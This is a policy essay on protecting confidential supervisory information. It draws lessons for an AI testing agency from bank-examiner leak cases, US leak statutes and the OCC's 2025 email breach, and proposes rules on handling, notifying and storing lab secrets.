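Official statistics and bank supervision both require people to go where the data is held. Statistical agencies also require results to be checked before they leave the room. The banking agencies have not adopted that rule, and nobody outside the agency reviews an examiner's notes. An economist using statistical records reads them on the computers of an agency that has no stake in her findings, while a bank examiner reads records on the computers of the bank she is judging.

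Banks can influence what their examiners see. A trade-group proposal, SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), favors "firm-controlled access" through the firm's own applications, screen-sharing or visits. When a bank shares its screen, its employee chooses which pages to open and how fast to scroll. An examiner with her own login can look around, but the bank's logs may show which files she opened and so what she is investigating. The ICBA, which represents community banks, also recommends giving examiners summaries or combined figures instead of some full documents, but whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out.

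Supervisors can limit a bank's influence over what examiners see. Examiners should be able to search the whole collection and choose their own sample, and the bank should certify in writing that it has not removed anything. When a bank offers a summary, an examiner should compare it with the original before accepting it. The power to demand a copy matters even if examiners seldom use it, because a bank has less reason to obstruct them if they can demand a copy anyway.

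Examiners who read a document without copying it also keep a weaker record. If the bank fails two years later and an inspector general asks whether the examiners missed a warning, their notes may show that they read the document but not what it said that day. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), which announced the new approach, promised that the agencies would have access "at all times during an examination" but did not address what happens afterward.

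One remedy is for the examiner to record a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters a single letter. The hash reveals almost nothing about the file, so the agency can store it safely. If the bank later produces the file, the agency can recalculate the hash to check whether it is the same version. The bank could still delete the file, so it would also need a legal duty to keep it, with a penalty large enough to deter deletion.

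Examiners also depend on the firm's systems working. A bank cannot show them its recovery plan if its network has failed, and neither can a lab if an intruder has locked its systems. The supervisor should keep an offline copy of anything it would need in such an emergency, even if it is sensitive.

Delay is the most obvious drawback for statistics, but it can affect supervision too. A bank and its examiners may spend days arguing over how to handle a file. The law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor therefore advises banks to identify their highly sensitive documents before an examination begins.

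A six-week check before release does little harm to an economist's table, but it could be dangerous for a finding that an AI model can help people hack into hospitals. An agency therefore needs a separate route for urgent warnings, with an official on duty who can clear one within hours. The person who checks the results should also work for the agency. A lab could have a few days to point out trade secrets in a report, but if it could veto the text, it could remove criticism too.

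### Three questions for sorting material

An agency can decide how to handle most material by asking three questions.

1. **How much harm would a copy do if it escaped?** The agency should assume that the worst likely reader gets it, and ask whether anyone could repair the damage. It should also count what it already holds, because each addition makes the collection a richer target.
2. **Will an official need to check the original again later?** This is likely if the agency may have to defend its decision, confirm a repair or investigate an accident.
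3. **Would a summary serve the purpose?** The official who has to use the information should answer this, after seeing the original.

If a copy would do little harm, the agency can take one and skip the other questions. Otherwise, the answers lead to one of four arrangements:

| Needs checking later? | Would a summary serve? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Compare the summary with the original on site, and keep only the summary |
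| No | No | Read the original on site, and take away only checked notes |
| Yes | Yes | Keep the checked summary and a hash of the original, which the firm must preserve |
| Yes | No | Read the original on site, and keep checked notes and a hash; take one copy, on a computer without a network connection, if the firm might lose or destroy the original |

A penetration test report might list each step a bank's testers took to get into its payment system through an old server. A thief could follow those steps, so a leaked copy would be very harmful until the bank fixed the server. Examiners will need to refer to the report again at their next visit to confirm the repair, but a summary would be enough for their file if it described the weakness, its seriousness and the repair date, and left out the server's address and the testers' commands. To judge whether the testers rated the weakness correctly,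 an examiner would still have to read the full report on the bank's own computers. She would then check the summary against it and take away only the summary and a hash of the full report.

The report is less dangerous after the repair, but it still shows how the bank's network fits together. The bank then has less reason to object if the examiners have a good reason to hold the full text. A frontier lab's report on a way around its model's safeguards could be handled the same way, except that any working instructions for an attack should stay in the lab even after the repair, unless an official needs to act on them.

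The answer is different for Eurostat's innovation survey because it depends on what the researcher wants to know. The intact file could harm a company, since a competitor might recognize the company by its exact turnover and narrow industry and then learn how much it spends on innovation. Eurostat keeps its own files available for later checks, so the researcher does not need to keep a copy for them.

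Less detailed data may be enough, depending on what she wants to know. To find what share of companies introduced a new product, she needs only a published table. To compare broad size classes, she can use the scientific-use file, which her university can hold. But suppose a subsidy goes only to companies with fewer than 100 employees, and she wants to compare those just below the limit with those just above it. The scientific-use file puts all companies with 50 to 249 employees in one class, so she would have to read the intact file in a secure room and have her results checked.

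## Deterring leaks by the people who are let in

Secure rooms and hashes limit the number of copies, but somebody still has to read the original, and that person can describe it to a friend or carry a printout home. Governments try to prevent this mainly by threatening punishment. Congress wrote laws specifically to punish leaks of official statistics. For leaks from bank supervision, prosecutors have relied on a general law against stealing government property, and the Justice Department now largely accepts that this law does not fit these cases.

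### Four criminal laws

| Law | Who can be guilty | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Act (13 U.S.C. 214) | Current and former Census Bureau staff, and outsiders who took its oath | The person disclosed confidential answers; the text mentions no state of mind | Five years in prison and $5,000, though a general sentencing law may allow a larger fine |
| CIPSEA | Sworn staff and agents of an agency that collects information under a statistical pledge | The person disclosed the information willfully, knowing that the law prohibited it | Five years and $250,000 |
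| Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) | Federal employees and a few named groups | The person disclosed a firm's secrets without legal authority; the text mentions no state of mind | One year, a fine and dismissal |
| Theft of government property (18 U.S.C. 641) | Anyone, including a person who receives the property | The person stole or knowingly misused something of value that belonged to the United States, disposed of it without authority, or knowingly kept it after someone else stole it | Ten years and a fine, or one year if it was worth $1,000 or less |

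Judges usually require some proof of a guilty mind even when a criminal law does not mention one. CIPSEA explicitly requires that the official knew the law prohibited disclosing that specific information. Under this rule, an evaluator who accidentally sent a lab's answers to the wrong address would not be guilty, and neither would one who honestly believed that the lab had consented. Training makes knowledge easier to prove. The Census Bureau makes its staff and sworn researchers repeat their confidentiality courses every year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

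The Census Act expressly covers people who have left the Bureau. CIPSEA refers only to someone "being an officer, employee, or agent", so a person who leaked after resigning might argue that it no longer applied. A judge could well reject that argument because the person learned the secret on the job, but a new law for AI should expressly cover former staff.

The Census Act, CIPSEA and the Trade Secrets Act have a larger gap. They punish disclosure, so they don't cover an official who copies a lab's file and hides it at home. Prosecutors could charge her with theft under section 641, but only if they could show that what she took was government property.

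The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute under any of these laws. The agency can refer a case, but neither it nor the lab can make the department bring charges. This could be awkward if the leak helped the department. If a CAISI employee secretly gave a lab's incident report to federal prosecutors, for example, those prosecutors' colleagues would decide whether to charge her.

### Insiders who took files

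Rohit Bansal examined banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for seven years before joining Goldman Sachs in July 2014. Goldman assigned him to advise a bank he had supervised, CFO reported, although the New York Fed had told him to stay away from it until early 2015. His friend Jason Gross, who still worked at the New York Fed, gave him about 35 documents on about 20 occasions, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*. Bansal shared the information with his new colleagues, and Goldman fired him when it found out where it came from.

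Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanors. In March 2016, the court sentenced Gross to probation and community service (Kass 2016, *Ex-Fed Staffer Dodges Jail After Leaking Docs To Goldman*). Bansal got two years' probation and a $5,000 fine. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State for failing to supervise Bansal, and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve, which found that the firm's staff had used confidential supervisory information in presentations to win clients.

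The Fed also permanently barred Bansal from the banking industry (Federal Reserve 2016) and started proceedings against a former Goldman managing director. The managing director accepted a permanent ban in April 2022, nearly six years later, but paid no fine (Federal Reserve 2022). For a banker in mid-career, a ban is probably a worse punishment than probation, and the Fed can impose one without asking the Justice Department.

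Jeffrey Cho, an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, took documents home while changing jobs in May 2015. He printed one confidential document less than a week before accepting an offer, 31 more afterward and three on the day he resigned. When the FBI questioned him, he denied taking the documents, then shredded most of them. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, which bars him from banking for at least ten years, according to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago Pleads Guilty* (2016).

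The FDIC lost more sensitive material that autumn. The largest banks must give it "living wills", plans for winding themselves up in a crisis, which can list their critical suppliers and the locations of their data centers. In August 2015 a senior employee in the office that reviews these plans applied for jobs at some of those banks. The day after hearing about a possible position at one bank, she printed information from its living will, according to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Employee at FDIC Convicted of Embezzling Confidential Documents*. She resigned on September 16, and on her last day she copied parts of several plans to USB drives.

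The FDIC had software that monitored copying, and its staff noticed the transfer on September 29. Police recovered a USB drive with parts of three plans and a paper summary of a fourth. *The FDIC's Controls for Mitigating the Risk of an Unauthorized Release* (2016), by the agency's inspector general, found that a control meant to block such copying had failed. Employees could also see more plans than their work required, and could keep copies outside the official system, where the office could not easily review or revoke their access. There had been earlier signs that this employee was a security risk, but the FDIC's planned program to spot such people had stalled.

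She was one of eight departing FDIC employees who improperly took sensitive information in late 2015 and early 2016. The other seven took personal data, and the FDIC eventually put the number of affected bank customers at 121,633. The FDIC told the banks about the stolen living wills within weeks but took at least eight months to tell customers about their data. The FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Response, Reporting, and Interactions with Congress Concerning Information Security Incidents* (2018) also found that the agency relied too heavily on written statements from the former employees about what they had done with the files.

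In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, told Congress that an employee had sent confidential records on about 256,000 consumers to a personal email account. The employee lost their job. A ban on USB drives would not have prevented the leak, because the employee used email.

John Rogers, a Federal Reserve adviser, stayed in his job while he passed on information. He had worked at the Fed for decades when he met a Chinese intelligence operative at a conference in 2017. Prosecutors said he printed restricted documents before trips to China, removed the confidentiality markings from others and emailed them to himself, then briefed his contacts in hotel rooms while pretending to teach classes. When the Fed's inspector general questioned him in February 2020, he said he had never shared restricted information outside the Fed. He stayed at the Fed until 2021 and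 was arrested in January 2025.

The jury acquitted Rogers of conspiring to steal the information but convicted him of lying to investigators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). In July 2026 a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison for lying, the Justice Department announced in *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*. That is the longest sentence in any of these cases.

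None of these people worked for a statistical agency, so their cases cannot show whether CIPSEA's five-year penalty deters anyone. Counting prosecutions under the statistical laws would not show this either, because agencies may dismiss leakers quietly or never notice the leaks. An AI agency could learn more by asking a trusted employee to try to take a dummy file out every few months, and recording how often and how quickly security staff notice.

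### When a secret is not property

Section 641 covers only government property, and two rulings have made it doubtful that a regulator's secrets qualify. It otherwise looks like the harshest of the four laws, since it applies to anyone and carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

The first was the Supreme Court's *Kelly v. United States* (2020). New Jersey officials had closed traffic lanes to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor who would not support the governor's re-election. The Court overturned their fraud convictions because they had misused regulatory power but had not tried to obtain money or property.

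The second concerned a consultant who had once worked for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programs. Contacts there told him how the agency planned to change its payments for certain treatments, and he told hedge funds, which traded on the information. A jury convicted him, one of his sources and others in the scheme. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the convictions. It compared the agency's plans to a newspaper's unpublished articles, which the Supreme Court had treated as property in an earlier case.

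After *Kelly*, the Justice Department changed sides and agreed that the theft and fraud convictions could not stand. In December 2022, the Second Circuit reversed its earlier view in *United States v. Blaszczak*. The majority reasoned that CMS, unlike a newspaper, sells nothing, and that after the leak the agency had lost no money and could still adopt, change or drop its plans. They concluded that the agency's information was regulatory and not a "thing of value" that could be stolen from it under section 641. One of the three judges dissented.

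A jury found the FDIC employee guilty in December 2018, but the trial judge acquitted her the next year. The government appealed, then dropped its appeal in April 2021 because the Solicitor General saw no meaningful difference between her case and the CMS one. Section 641 protects the government's property, and the FDIC had no more commercial use for the living wills than CMS had for its payment rates, even though the living wills contain banks' secrets that would be worth a great deal to their rivals.

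Courts overturned another set of convictions in 2023. The audit firm KPMG had hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, and used them to learn which of its audits the board would inspect. Board employees were looking for jobs at KPMG at the time, according to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*. Six people pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. The case later failed over the definition of property, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger*. Prosecutors conceded that the inspection plans had value only in the exercise of regulatory power.

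These rulings help explain why the OCC wants to remove the reference to criminal penalties from its disclosure rule, which now warns that misusing its information may break section 641. The OCC thinks the warning may be legally wrong, and would also delete it from its bulletins and examination reports. The footnotes to its August proposal cite *Kelly*, *Blaszczak* and a Justice Department brief stating that confidential government information must typically have economic value to the agency itself to count as property under two federal fraud laws. The department wrote that a related analysis, though not necessarily an identical one, applies to section 641. (A model agreement at the end of the proposal still cites section 641, apparently by oversight.)

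The OCC would still report leaks by its own employees to an inspector general and could still use its civil powers against banks and bankers. It would expect to refer a leak for prosecution only in extraordinary circumstances.

The law may change again. The Second Circuit's rulings bind federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Supreme Court's Recent Interpretation of Wire Fraud* argues that a later Supreme Court decision makes confidential government information property after all. *United States v. Blaszczak*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' summary of its brief, gives a good reason to resist that result. It warns that if an agency could create property by marking a document "confidential", the theft law would become an official-secrets act. An official who told a reporter about a safety failure could then face ten years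 in prison.

### A leak law for AI

The law protects a lab's own secrets better than it protects an agency's findings about the lab. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. An official who copied model weights to sell could face the same charges, because the weights would still belong to the lab and have an obvious market value.

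If a CAISI evaluator told a rival lab that an unreleased model had failed a security test, section 641 probably would not apply, because the finding is CAISI's and CAISI does not sell its findings. The lab that built the model might struggle to claim the finding as its own trade secret. The Trade Secrets Act might cover the leak if the finding revealed how the model works, but the maximum prison sentence would be one year.

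Congress could avoid the argument about property by making it a crime to disclose protected AI information, whatever it is worth and whoever owns it. CIPSEA's state-of-mind test would fit, since it spares people who make honest mistakes. The law should cover former staff, contractors and outside testers. It should also create a lesser offense of removing material without permission, which would have covered Cho and the FDIC employee without a dispute over ownership. It should exempt disclosures to an inspector general or the responsible committees of Congress, so that officials can report that the agency is ignoring a danger.

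A longer maximum sentence would do little by itself. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and Cho kept printing for two weeks as if he did not expect to be caught. A civil ban may deter AI experts more than a prison term that judges seldom impose. An AI supervisor with the Fed's power could bar a leaker from working at any frontier lab, subject to appeal in court. A lab that used a rival's secrets should be fined more than it gained, as Goldman was, because the leaker alone could never pay such a fine.

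### Experts who change jobs

Bansal, Cho and the FDIC employee all took or received secrets around the time they changed employers, and the KPMG scheme depended on such moves. The problem is worse in AI testing because few people can judge a frontier model and most of the jobs for them are at the labs. An agency that refused to hire anyone who might return to a lab would have trouble finding staff.

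Agencies usually handle conflicts of interest by keeping officials away from their former employers' business. This prevents favoritism but does little to stop leaks by testers hired from AI labs. A tester who plans to return to her old lab learns nothing new by testing its model, but she could take back what she learns from testing its competitors' models. If the agency kept her away from those too, she would have no models to test.

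A cooling-off period addresses this directly. Federal law already prohibits a senior bank examiner from working for a bank for a year after leaving the government if she had broad responsibility for examining it during two or more of her last 12 months. For AI the ban would have to cover every frontier lab, since a tester who knew one lab's secrets could take them to any of the others. That makes it expensive. Suppose a lab would pay an engineer $500,000 a year and the agency pays her $150,000:

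| Choice | Income she gives up |
|---|---|
| Two years at the agency, with no cooling-off period | $700,000 |
| The same, followed by a year without pay | $1,200,000 |
| The same, followed by a year on her agency salary | $1,050,000 |
| The same, followed by six months on her agency salary | $875,000 |

The six-month version raises the cost of public service to her by a quarter and costs the agency $75,000. During that time she could teach or do unclassified work for the agency. Many test scores would lose their commercial value within six months, but a training method would not, so people who see such methods should wait longer, and the agency should let very few people see them.

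The rule also has to bind the new employer. The New York Fed had told Bansal to stay away from his former bank, and Goldman assigned him to that bank's account anyway. A lab that hires a former tester should certify what she will work on, and pay a penalty if the certificate is false. When a tester leaves, the agency should also replace the test questions she knew, as the KPMG case suggests. This adds to the cost of building tests but does not discourage anyone from joining the agency.

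**Financial stakes.** A ban on holding shares must cover the whole industry, because a tester with shares in one lab could profit from damaging another. Federal law reduces the burden of selling by letting officials postpone capital gains tax when ethics rules force them to sell. But lab employees often receive much of their pay in shares that they cannot sell without the company's consent, or that they lose if they leave early. A strict ban would therefore exclude many of the best-informed candidates. The agency could let these candidates advise on test design, without seeing any lab's results, until they have sold their shares.

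**Access logs** record what people did and put off few recruits. CIPSEA requires the three agencies that share business data to keep records identifying who has access to it. Logs help only if someone reviews them, and the FDIC lacked the procedures and staff to review alerts from its monitoring software promptly. It also didn't start restricting USB drives until March 2016, according to the FDIC OIG.

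An AI agency with a few dozen testers could check every large download and print job the same day, and it should check most closely when someone is about to leave. Testers should have to report job talks with a lab as soon as they begin, and the agency should then automatically suspend their access to lab files. Some people will hide the talks to avoid this, but they will be less tempted if the suspension is routine and their pay continues. The penalty for hiding the talks can be dismissal and a longer cooling-off period.

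**Security clearances** hurt recruitment the most. They take months, and the government rarely gives them to people who are not US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. They are also weaker protection than they seem. The FDIC carried out background investigations, and an initial check could not have detected Rogers's relationship with his Chinese contact, because they met after he had been at the Fed for decades.

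The agency should therefore require full clearances only for people who handle model weights or working attack instructions, because a single leak of either could do lasting damage. Testers who see only scores and transcripts that omit such instructions could undergo a lighter check, like the Census Bureau's. Each year, everyone should report foreign travel, outside income and approaches from foreign officials, and an investigator should compare those reports with the access logs. An investigator making that comparison would have had reason to look into Rogers's repeated trips to China, and the documents he printed before them, long before 2020.

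## Preparing for the agency itself to be hacked

An outsider who takes over an administrator's account can bypass oaths, clearances and secure rooms. In February 2025 the OCC, which supervises national banks, learned that someone had been reading its staff's email through such an account. Several large banks then sent it less information, although the law gives them little right to withhold any. An agency that holds AI labs' secrets needs a plan for a similar breach, and some of its losses would be harder to repair than the OCC's.

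### The break-in at the OCC

The intruder used a service account, which is an account that software uses for routine jobs. This one had administrator rights over the OCC's email, so a single set of credentials opened many mailboxes. They included those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors, according to Tech Monitor's summary of Bloomberg reporting. Finextra reported that the intrusion began in June 2023 and affected more than 100 accounts and 150,000 emails. Sagalow (2025), writing for S&P Global, dated the start to May 2023. On either date, the intruder had access for about 20 months.

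On February 11, 2025, a Microsoft security team warned the OCC of unusual traffic between the service account and staff mailboxes. The logins came through a commercial service that hides a user's location. The next day the OCC confirmed that the activity was unauthorized, disabled the account, and reported the incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

Two weeks later the OCC (2025) told the public that it had "identified, isolated and resolved" an incident involving a "limited number" of email accounts. Its staff had checked email logs back to 2022, and it saw no sign of any effect on the financial sector. Logs show which messages somebody opened, but not what those messages reveal. As the agency and its contractors read the messages, the breach looked more serious. On April 7 the OCC decided that it was a "major incident" under federal information security law, and it told Congress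 the next day.

The OCC (2025) then acknowledged that the emails held highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Rodney Hood, the acting comptroller, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings", so someone inside the agency may already have pointed out a weakness.

ABA Banking Journal's *OCC issues statement for banks on recent data breach* (2025) reports that the agency gave trade groups a statement on April 10. Its letter to the banks' chief executives is dated April 14, 61 days after it confirmed the intrusion. In that letter, the OCC (2025) wrote that it knew which mailboxes and messages the intruder had opened, and when, but was still working out what was in them. American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web* reports that the agency didn't know whether any of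 the material had reached criminal markets.

The public still has little independent explanation of what went wrong. The Treasury Office of Inspector General oversees the OCC, but the discussion of cyber threats in its *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of the Treasury* (2025) does not mention the breach. Neither do the highlights it published for April to September 2025 (Treasury Office of Inspector General, 2026), nor the opening message of its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) for the following six months. The office had 199 full-time staff at the end of the first period and 154 at the end of the second, so it may have lacked the staff to investigate. It may also have written a report that it cannot publish.

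Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, told a House hearing on December 1, 2026, that the agency had since hired a new chief of information security and a technology chief from the banking industry (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*).

### How the banks reacted

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically after the breach, Bloomberg reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Sagalow, citing media reports, wrote that Bank of America had also paused some electronic sharing. Some banks had learned how serious the breach was only from the press. The OCC had told them the names of some employees whose accounts the intruder had entered, but not what kinds of data were involved.

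Banks had reason to worry about more than their accounts, because they routinely send the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses, which could show a hacker where to attack. Some of what they send concerns National Security Letters, secret government demands for records that can identify the targets of terrorism and espionage investigations.

Citigroup kept sharing as before. It was under a consent order, which a bank agrees to and which gives the OCC tighter control over it. The order may explain why Citigroup kept sharing, though nobody at the bank confirmed this.

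Two former OCC lawyers disagreed about the pause. David Weber told Robertson and colleagues that it signaled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". Carleton Goss told Sagalow that the pause was not crazy, because banks also have legal and contractual duties to keep other people's information confidential. Weber probably overstated the problem, because the banks had closed one channel but had not refused to be examined, and the OCC's examiners at the banks could still see what they needed.

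Still, the episode exposed a limit on the OCC's legal powers. Its right to look into all of a bank's affairs does not settle how the bank should send documents. An agency that has just lost thousands of documents is also in a poor position to punish a bank for being careful. Robertson and colleagues mentioned no threat of a penalty. If the consent order did keep Citigroup's files coming, the OCC's power worked best on a bank already in trouble.

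CAISI would be much worse off, because it relies on agreements with the labs and has no examiners stationed there. If several labs stopped sending material after a breach, testing could stop altogether, perhaps just when a dangerous model was close to release. The testing agreement should therefore allow a lab to stop transferring files after a breach, but require it to let the agency's testers work on the lab's own computers until an independent expert has confirmed that the agency's systems are safe. Labs that have already accepted this arrangement would have less reason to invent their own.

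### The 72-hour promise

In July 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC promised to warn banks of potential or confirmed material compromises of confidential supervisory information as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, welcomed the promise of timely notice, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026).

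The 72 hours do not run from the discovery of a break-in. Two things must happen first: the agency must have a "reasonable basis to believe a compromise has occurred", and it must have worked out which banks the compromise affects. The promise is also "subject to applicable legal considerations". Applied to the OCC's 2025 dates, the starting point matters far more than the number of hours:

| The clock starts when... | Date in 2025 | Latest notice | Days after February 12 |
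|---|---|---|---|
| the agency confirms the intrusion | February 12 | February 15 | 3 |
| it finds that the breach is a major incident | April 7 | April 10 | 57 |
| it also knows which banks are affected | Not before April 14 | April 17 or later | 64 or more |

The third row matches the promise most closely. On April 14 the OCC was still reviewing the stolen messages and, Robertson and colleagues reported at the time, had not yet decided whether it needed to alert any bank. It could therefore have kept the 2026 promise to the letter and still told the banks later than it did. It would arguably have missed "as soon as practicable", but no bank could sue over that.

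Pape contrasted the binding rule that banks report incidents to their regulators within 36 hours with the agencies' unenforceable 72-hour rule. The contrast is fair on enforcement but less fair on the hours. The banks' rule covers events that disrupt their services or are reasonably likely to, according to National Mortgage News' *7 data breach reporting rules banks need to understand*. A thief who quietly copied files and left everything running might not trigger it, and the agencies' rule doesn't handle silent theft well either.

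The July promise also gives an agency more time if it is slow to recognize a breach, and there is evidence that some are. The Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded that the Board's information security program was "no longer effective", partly because of how it classified confidential supervisory information (CIGFO 2026, *2026 Annual Report*). In September 2026 the same inspector general reported weaknesses in how the Fed identifies and resolves security incidents (Volkova 2026, *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which did not join the July promise, had no defined process for telling the firms it supervises about a breach, even though an examiner's leak in 2023 had affected 46 of them.

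Earlier notice is possible. In November 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, found an intruder in part of its systems. It took some systems offline and posted a notice on its filing website without saying which systems were involved or whether the intruder had taken anything (Otto 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*). It also extended filing deadlines and kept a telephone hotline open for urgent reports. Banks learned very little from the notice, but they could start checking what they had recently filed.

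### The attack on the Census Bureau's servers

The Census Bureau's defenses also failed, in January 2020, but the intruder could reach much less. The attack targeted servers that staff used to log in remotely. The manufacturer had announced a serious flaw in the servers on December 17, 2019, with steps to block it. The Bureau's incident response team attended two meetings about the flaw in early January but did not contact the people who ran the servers. The attack began on January 11, using a publicly available method. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2021) concluded in *The U.S. Census Bureau's Mishandling of a January 2020 Cybersecurity Incident* that the attack would probably have failed at the outset if the Bureau had followed the manufacturer's steps.

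The intruder changed account data and created new user accounts on the servers, then tried to set up a hidden way back in. The attempt failed because the Bureau had divided its network into segments, and its firewalls blocked the servers from contacting the intruder's computers. Staff told the auditors that the servers gave no access to the networks for the 2020 census.

The Bureau kept the damage small even though it detected the attack slowly. The firewalls blocked the first outgoing messages on January 13, but nobody noticed that the servers had been compromised until January 28, because the Bureau used its monitoring software to investigate past events and had not set it to send alerts. It also had too few logs to investigate properly, so it is harder to be certain what the intruder did. At the OCC, one account could open more than 100 mailboxes, so slow detection did far more damage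 there.

The Census and OCC breaches are only partly comparable, because the Census intruder broke into an entry point while the OCC's intruder controlled an account that already had wide access. But an AI agency can decide in advance how much any one account can access, even though it cannot be sure of catching every intruder quickly.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

The OCC reset every credential in its Microsoft system, which shut the intruder out. The stolen information about banks will also lose much of its value with time, as banks publish their results and repair the weaknesses described in the emails. Some AI material follows the same pattern, but the most dangerous kinds do not:

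| Stolen material | What reduces the harm | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Password to a lab's test system | Replacing it | Minutes |
| Scores of an unreleased model | Releasing the model | Weeks or months |
| Report of a way around safeguards | Repairing the safeguards | Days to months |
| The agency's secret test questions | Writing new ones | Months |
| Working instructions for an attack | Strengthening the targets | Often years |
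| Model weights | Better defenses, and newer models that make the stolen one less of an advantage | Years |

Changing passwords or repairing the breached system does not affect a stolen copy of a model's weights. The copy keeps all the capabilities it had when stolen, even after newer models surpass it.

If model weights are stolen from the agency, it should warn the people the model could be used against as well as the lab, whereas after a theft of bank data it is the banks that need to know. If CAISI's tests had shown that the stolen model was good at breaking into hospital computers, the officials who protect hospitals would need that result within hours, so that hospitals could fix the flaws the model tends to find. The lab should agree beforehand that the agency may share test results if the weights are stolen.

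Weights have one advantage for defenders, which is that their size makes them slow to copy. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, and the agency limits the outgoing connection from the computer that holds them to 10 million bits per second. Copying the model out would take a little over nine days. The OCC's 150,000 emails, at an average of 100 kilobytes each, would pass through the same connection in under three and a half hours. A speed limit therefore gives the agency time to catch a thief who is copying weights, but only if an alarm goes off, because an intruder with 20 months of access would have time to finish.

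### A breach plan for AI material

An agency can limit what a hacker steals by holding less lab data and deleting it sooner. Suppose an agency receives one lab file a month and has kept them all for ten years. An intruder who stays for 20 months could read the 120 old files and the 20 that arrive during the intrusion. If the agency deleted each file after two months, the intruder would get 22 files instead of 140. Only quick detection protects the files that arrive during an intrusion. If the agency also caught the intruder within a month, the intruder would get three files.

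SIFMA recommends that a firm and its regulator agree in writing, before any transfer, where the file will be stored, who may open it, and when and how the regulator will dispose of it. If they can't yet set a disposal date, they should set dates to review the question. An AI agency should also be able to show the lab a record of each deletion, including deletion from backups, where old files often survive.

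**Confidential information should stay out of email.** Each message leaves copies with the sender and every recipient, and people rarely delete them. Lisa Sotto, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Sagalow that email is not among the safer ways to send or keep data, and recommended platforms built for encrypted sharing. Testers will still want to discuss results by email, so the rule has to cover their own writing too. SIFMA notes that even when a firm briefs its regulator only orally, the meeting notes need the same protection as a document. An email should say only that a result is ready on the secure system.

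A file-sharing platform can be hacked as well. After the breach, the OCC asked outside experts to check the two systems that banks use to send it files. If all the labs' secrets moved from email to one shared platform, a single breach could still expose them all.

**The agency should store each lab's files separately, with a different encryption key for each lab.** No administrator or service account should be able to open the files of two labs. An intruder who took over one account could then reach only one lab's files, and the agency would know at once whose files were at risk. The OCC needed more than two months of reading to work that out. Testers who need to compare labs can usually do so with scores alone, in a separate area that holds no transcripts or weights.

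This costs more than a shared system and will slow down staff who work on several models. The agency could reasonably start with transcripts that contain attack instructions and with any weights, and leave ordinary correspondence until later.

**The agency should log every time someone opens a file.** The log should record the account, the file, the lab it came from and the time. The agency should keep the log on a computer that the main system's administrators cannot alter, so that an intruder who gains their access cannot erase the evidence. The system must also alert someone when an account behaves strangely. The agency can cheaply add a decoy, such as a folder named after a lab that does not exist. No tester has a reason to open it, so the agency should immediately call anyone who does.

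The agency should contact every lab with material on the affected system within 24 hours of a credible warning, before it knows what the intruder took. Under this rule, the OCC would have notified banks by February 12, the day after Microsoft's warning. The banks could then have searched their own records for what they had sent, since a sender usually keeps a copy. The OCC offered to help with this only in its April letter, by giving banks a list of the email domains that appeared in the compromised messages.

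The notice could come in stages:

1. Within 24 hours, a telephone call to a named person at each lab, saying which system is affected and since when.
2. Within 72 hours, a list of the lab's files on that system and which of them the logs show somebody opened.
3. Every week after that, an update until the agency has finished its review, even if nothing has changed.

The agency has to give the warning by telephone, using a number it also keeps on paper, because an intruder who can read its email would read the warning too.

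There are good objections to early notice. Many warnings will turn out to be false, and labs may start to ignore them. But false alarms are less of a burden than they seem, because a lab can respond to most of them by changing credentials and checking its records. A lab might also leak the news. Finally, investigators sometimes want to watch an intruder for a few days before acting, and a lab that suddenly changed its behavior could alert the intruder. This can justify a short delay if a senior official approves it in writing, but it would not have justified one by the OCC, which had disabled the account on February 12 and had nothing left to conceal from the intruder. For weights or attack instructions, even a few hours of delay needs a very strong reason.

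A statute or signed agreement should set out the duty and the consequence of breaching it. If the agency misses a deadline, testing could automatically fall back to the lab's own computers, without the lab having to prove any harm.

After the 2020 attack, the Census Bureau held no meeting to review what had gone wrong. A member of the response team told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that requests for information from outside bodies had taken up the team's time. An AI agency should therefore name somebody in advance whose only job after a breach is to answer Congress, auditors and the press, so that the technical staff have time to respond to the breach and review it.

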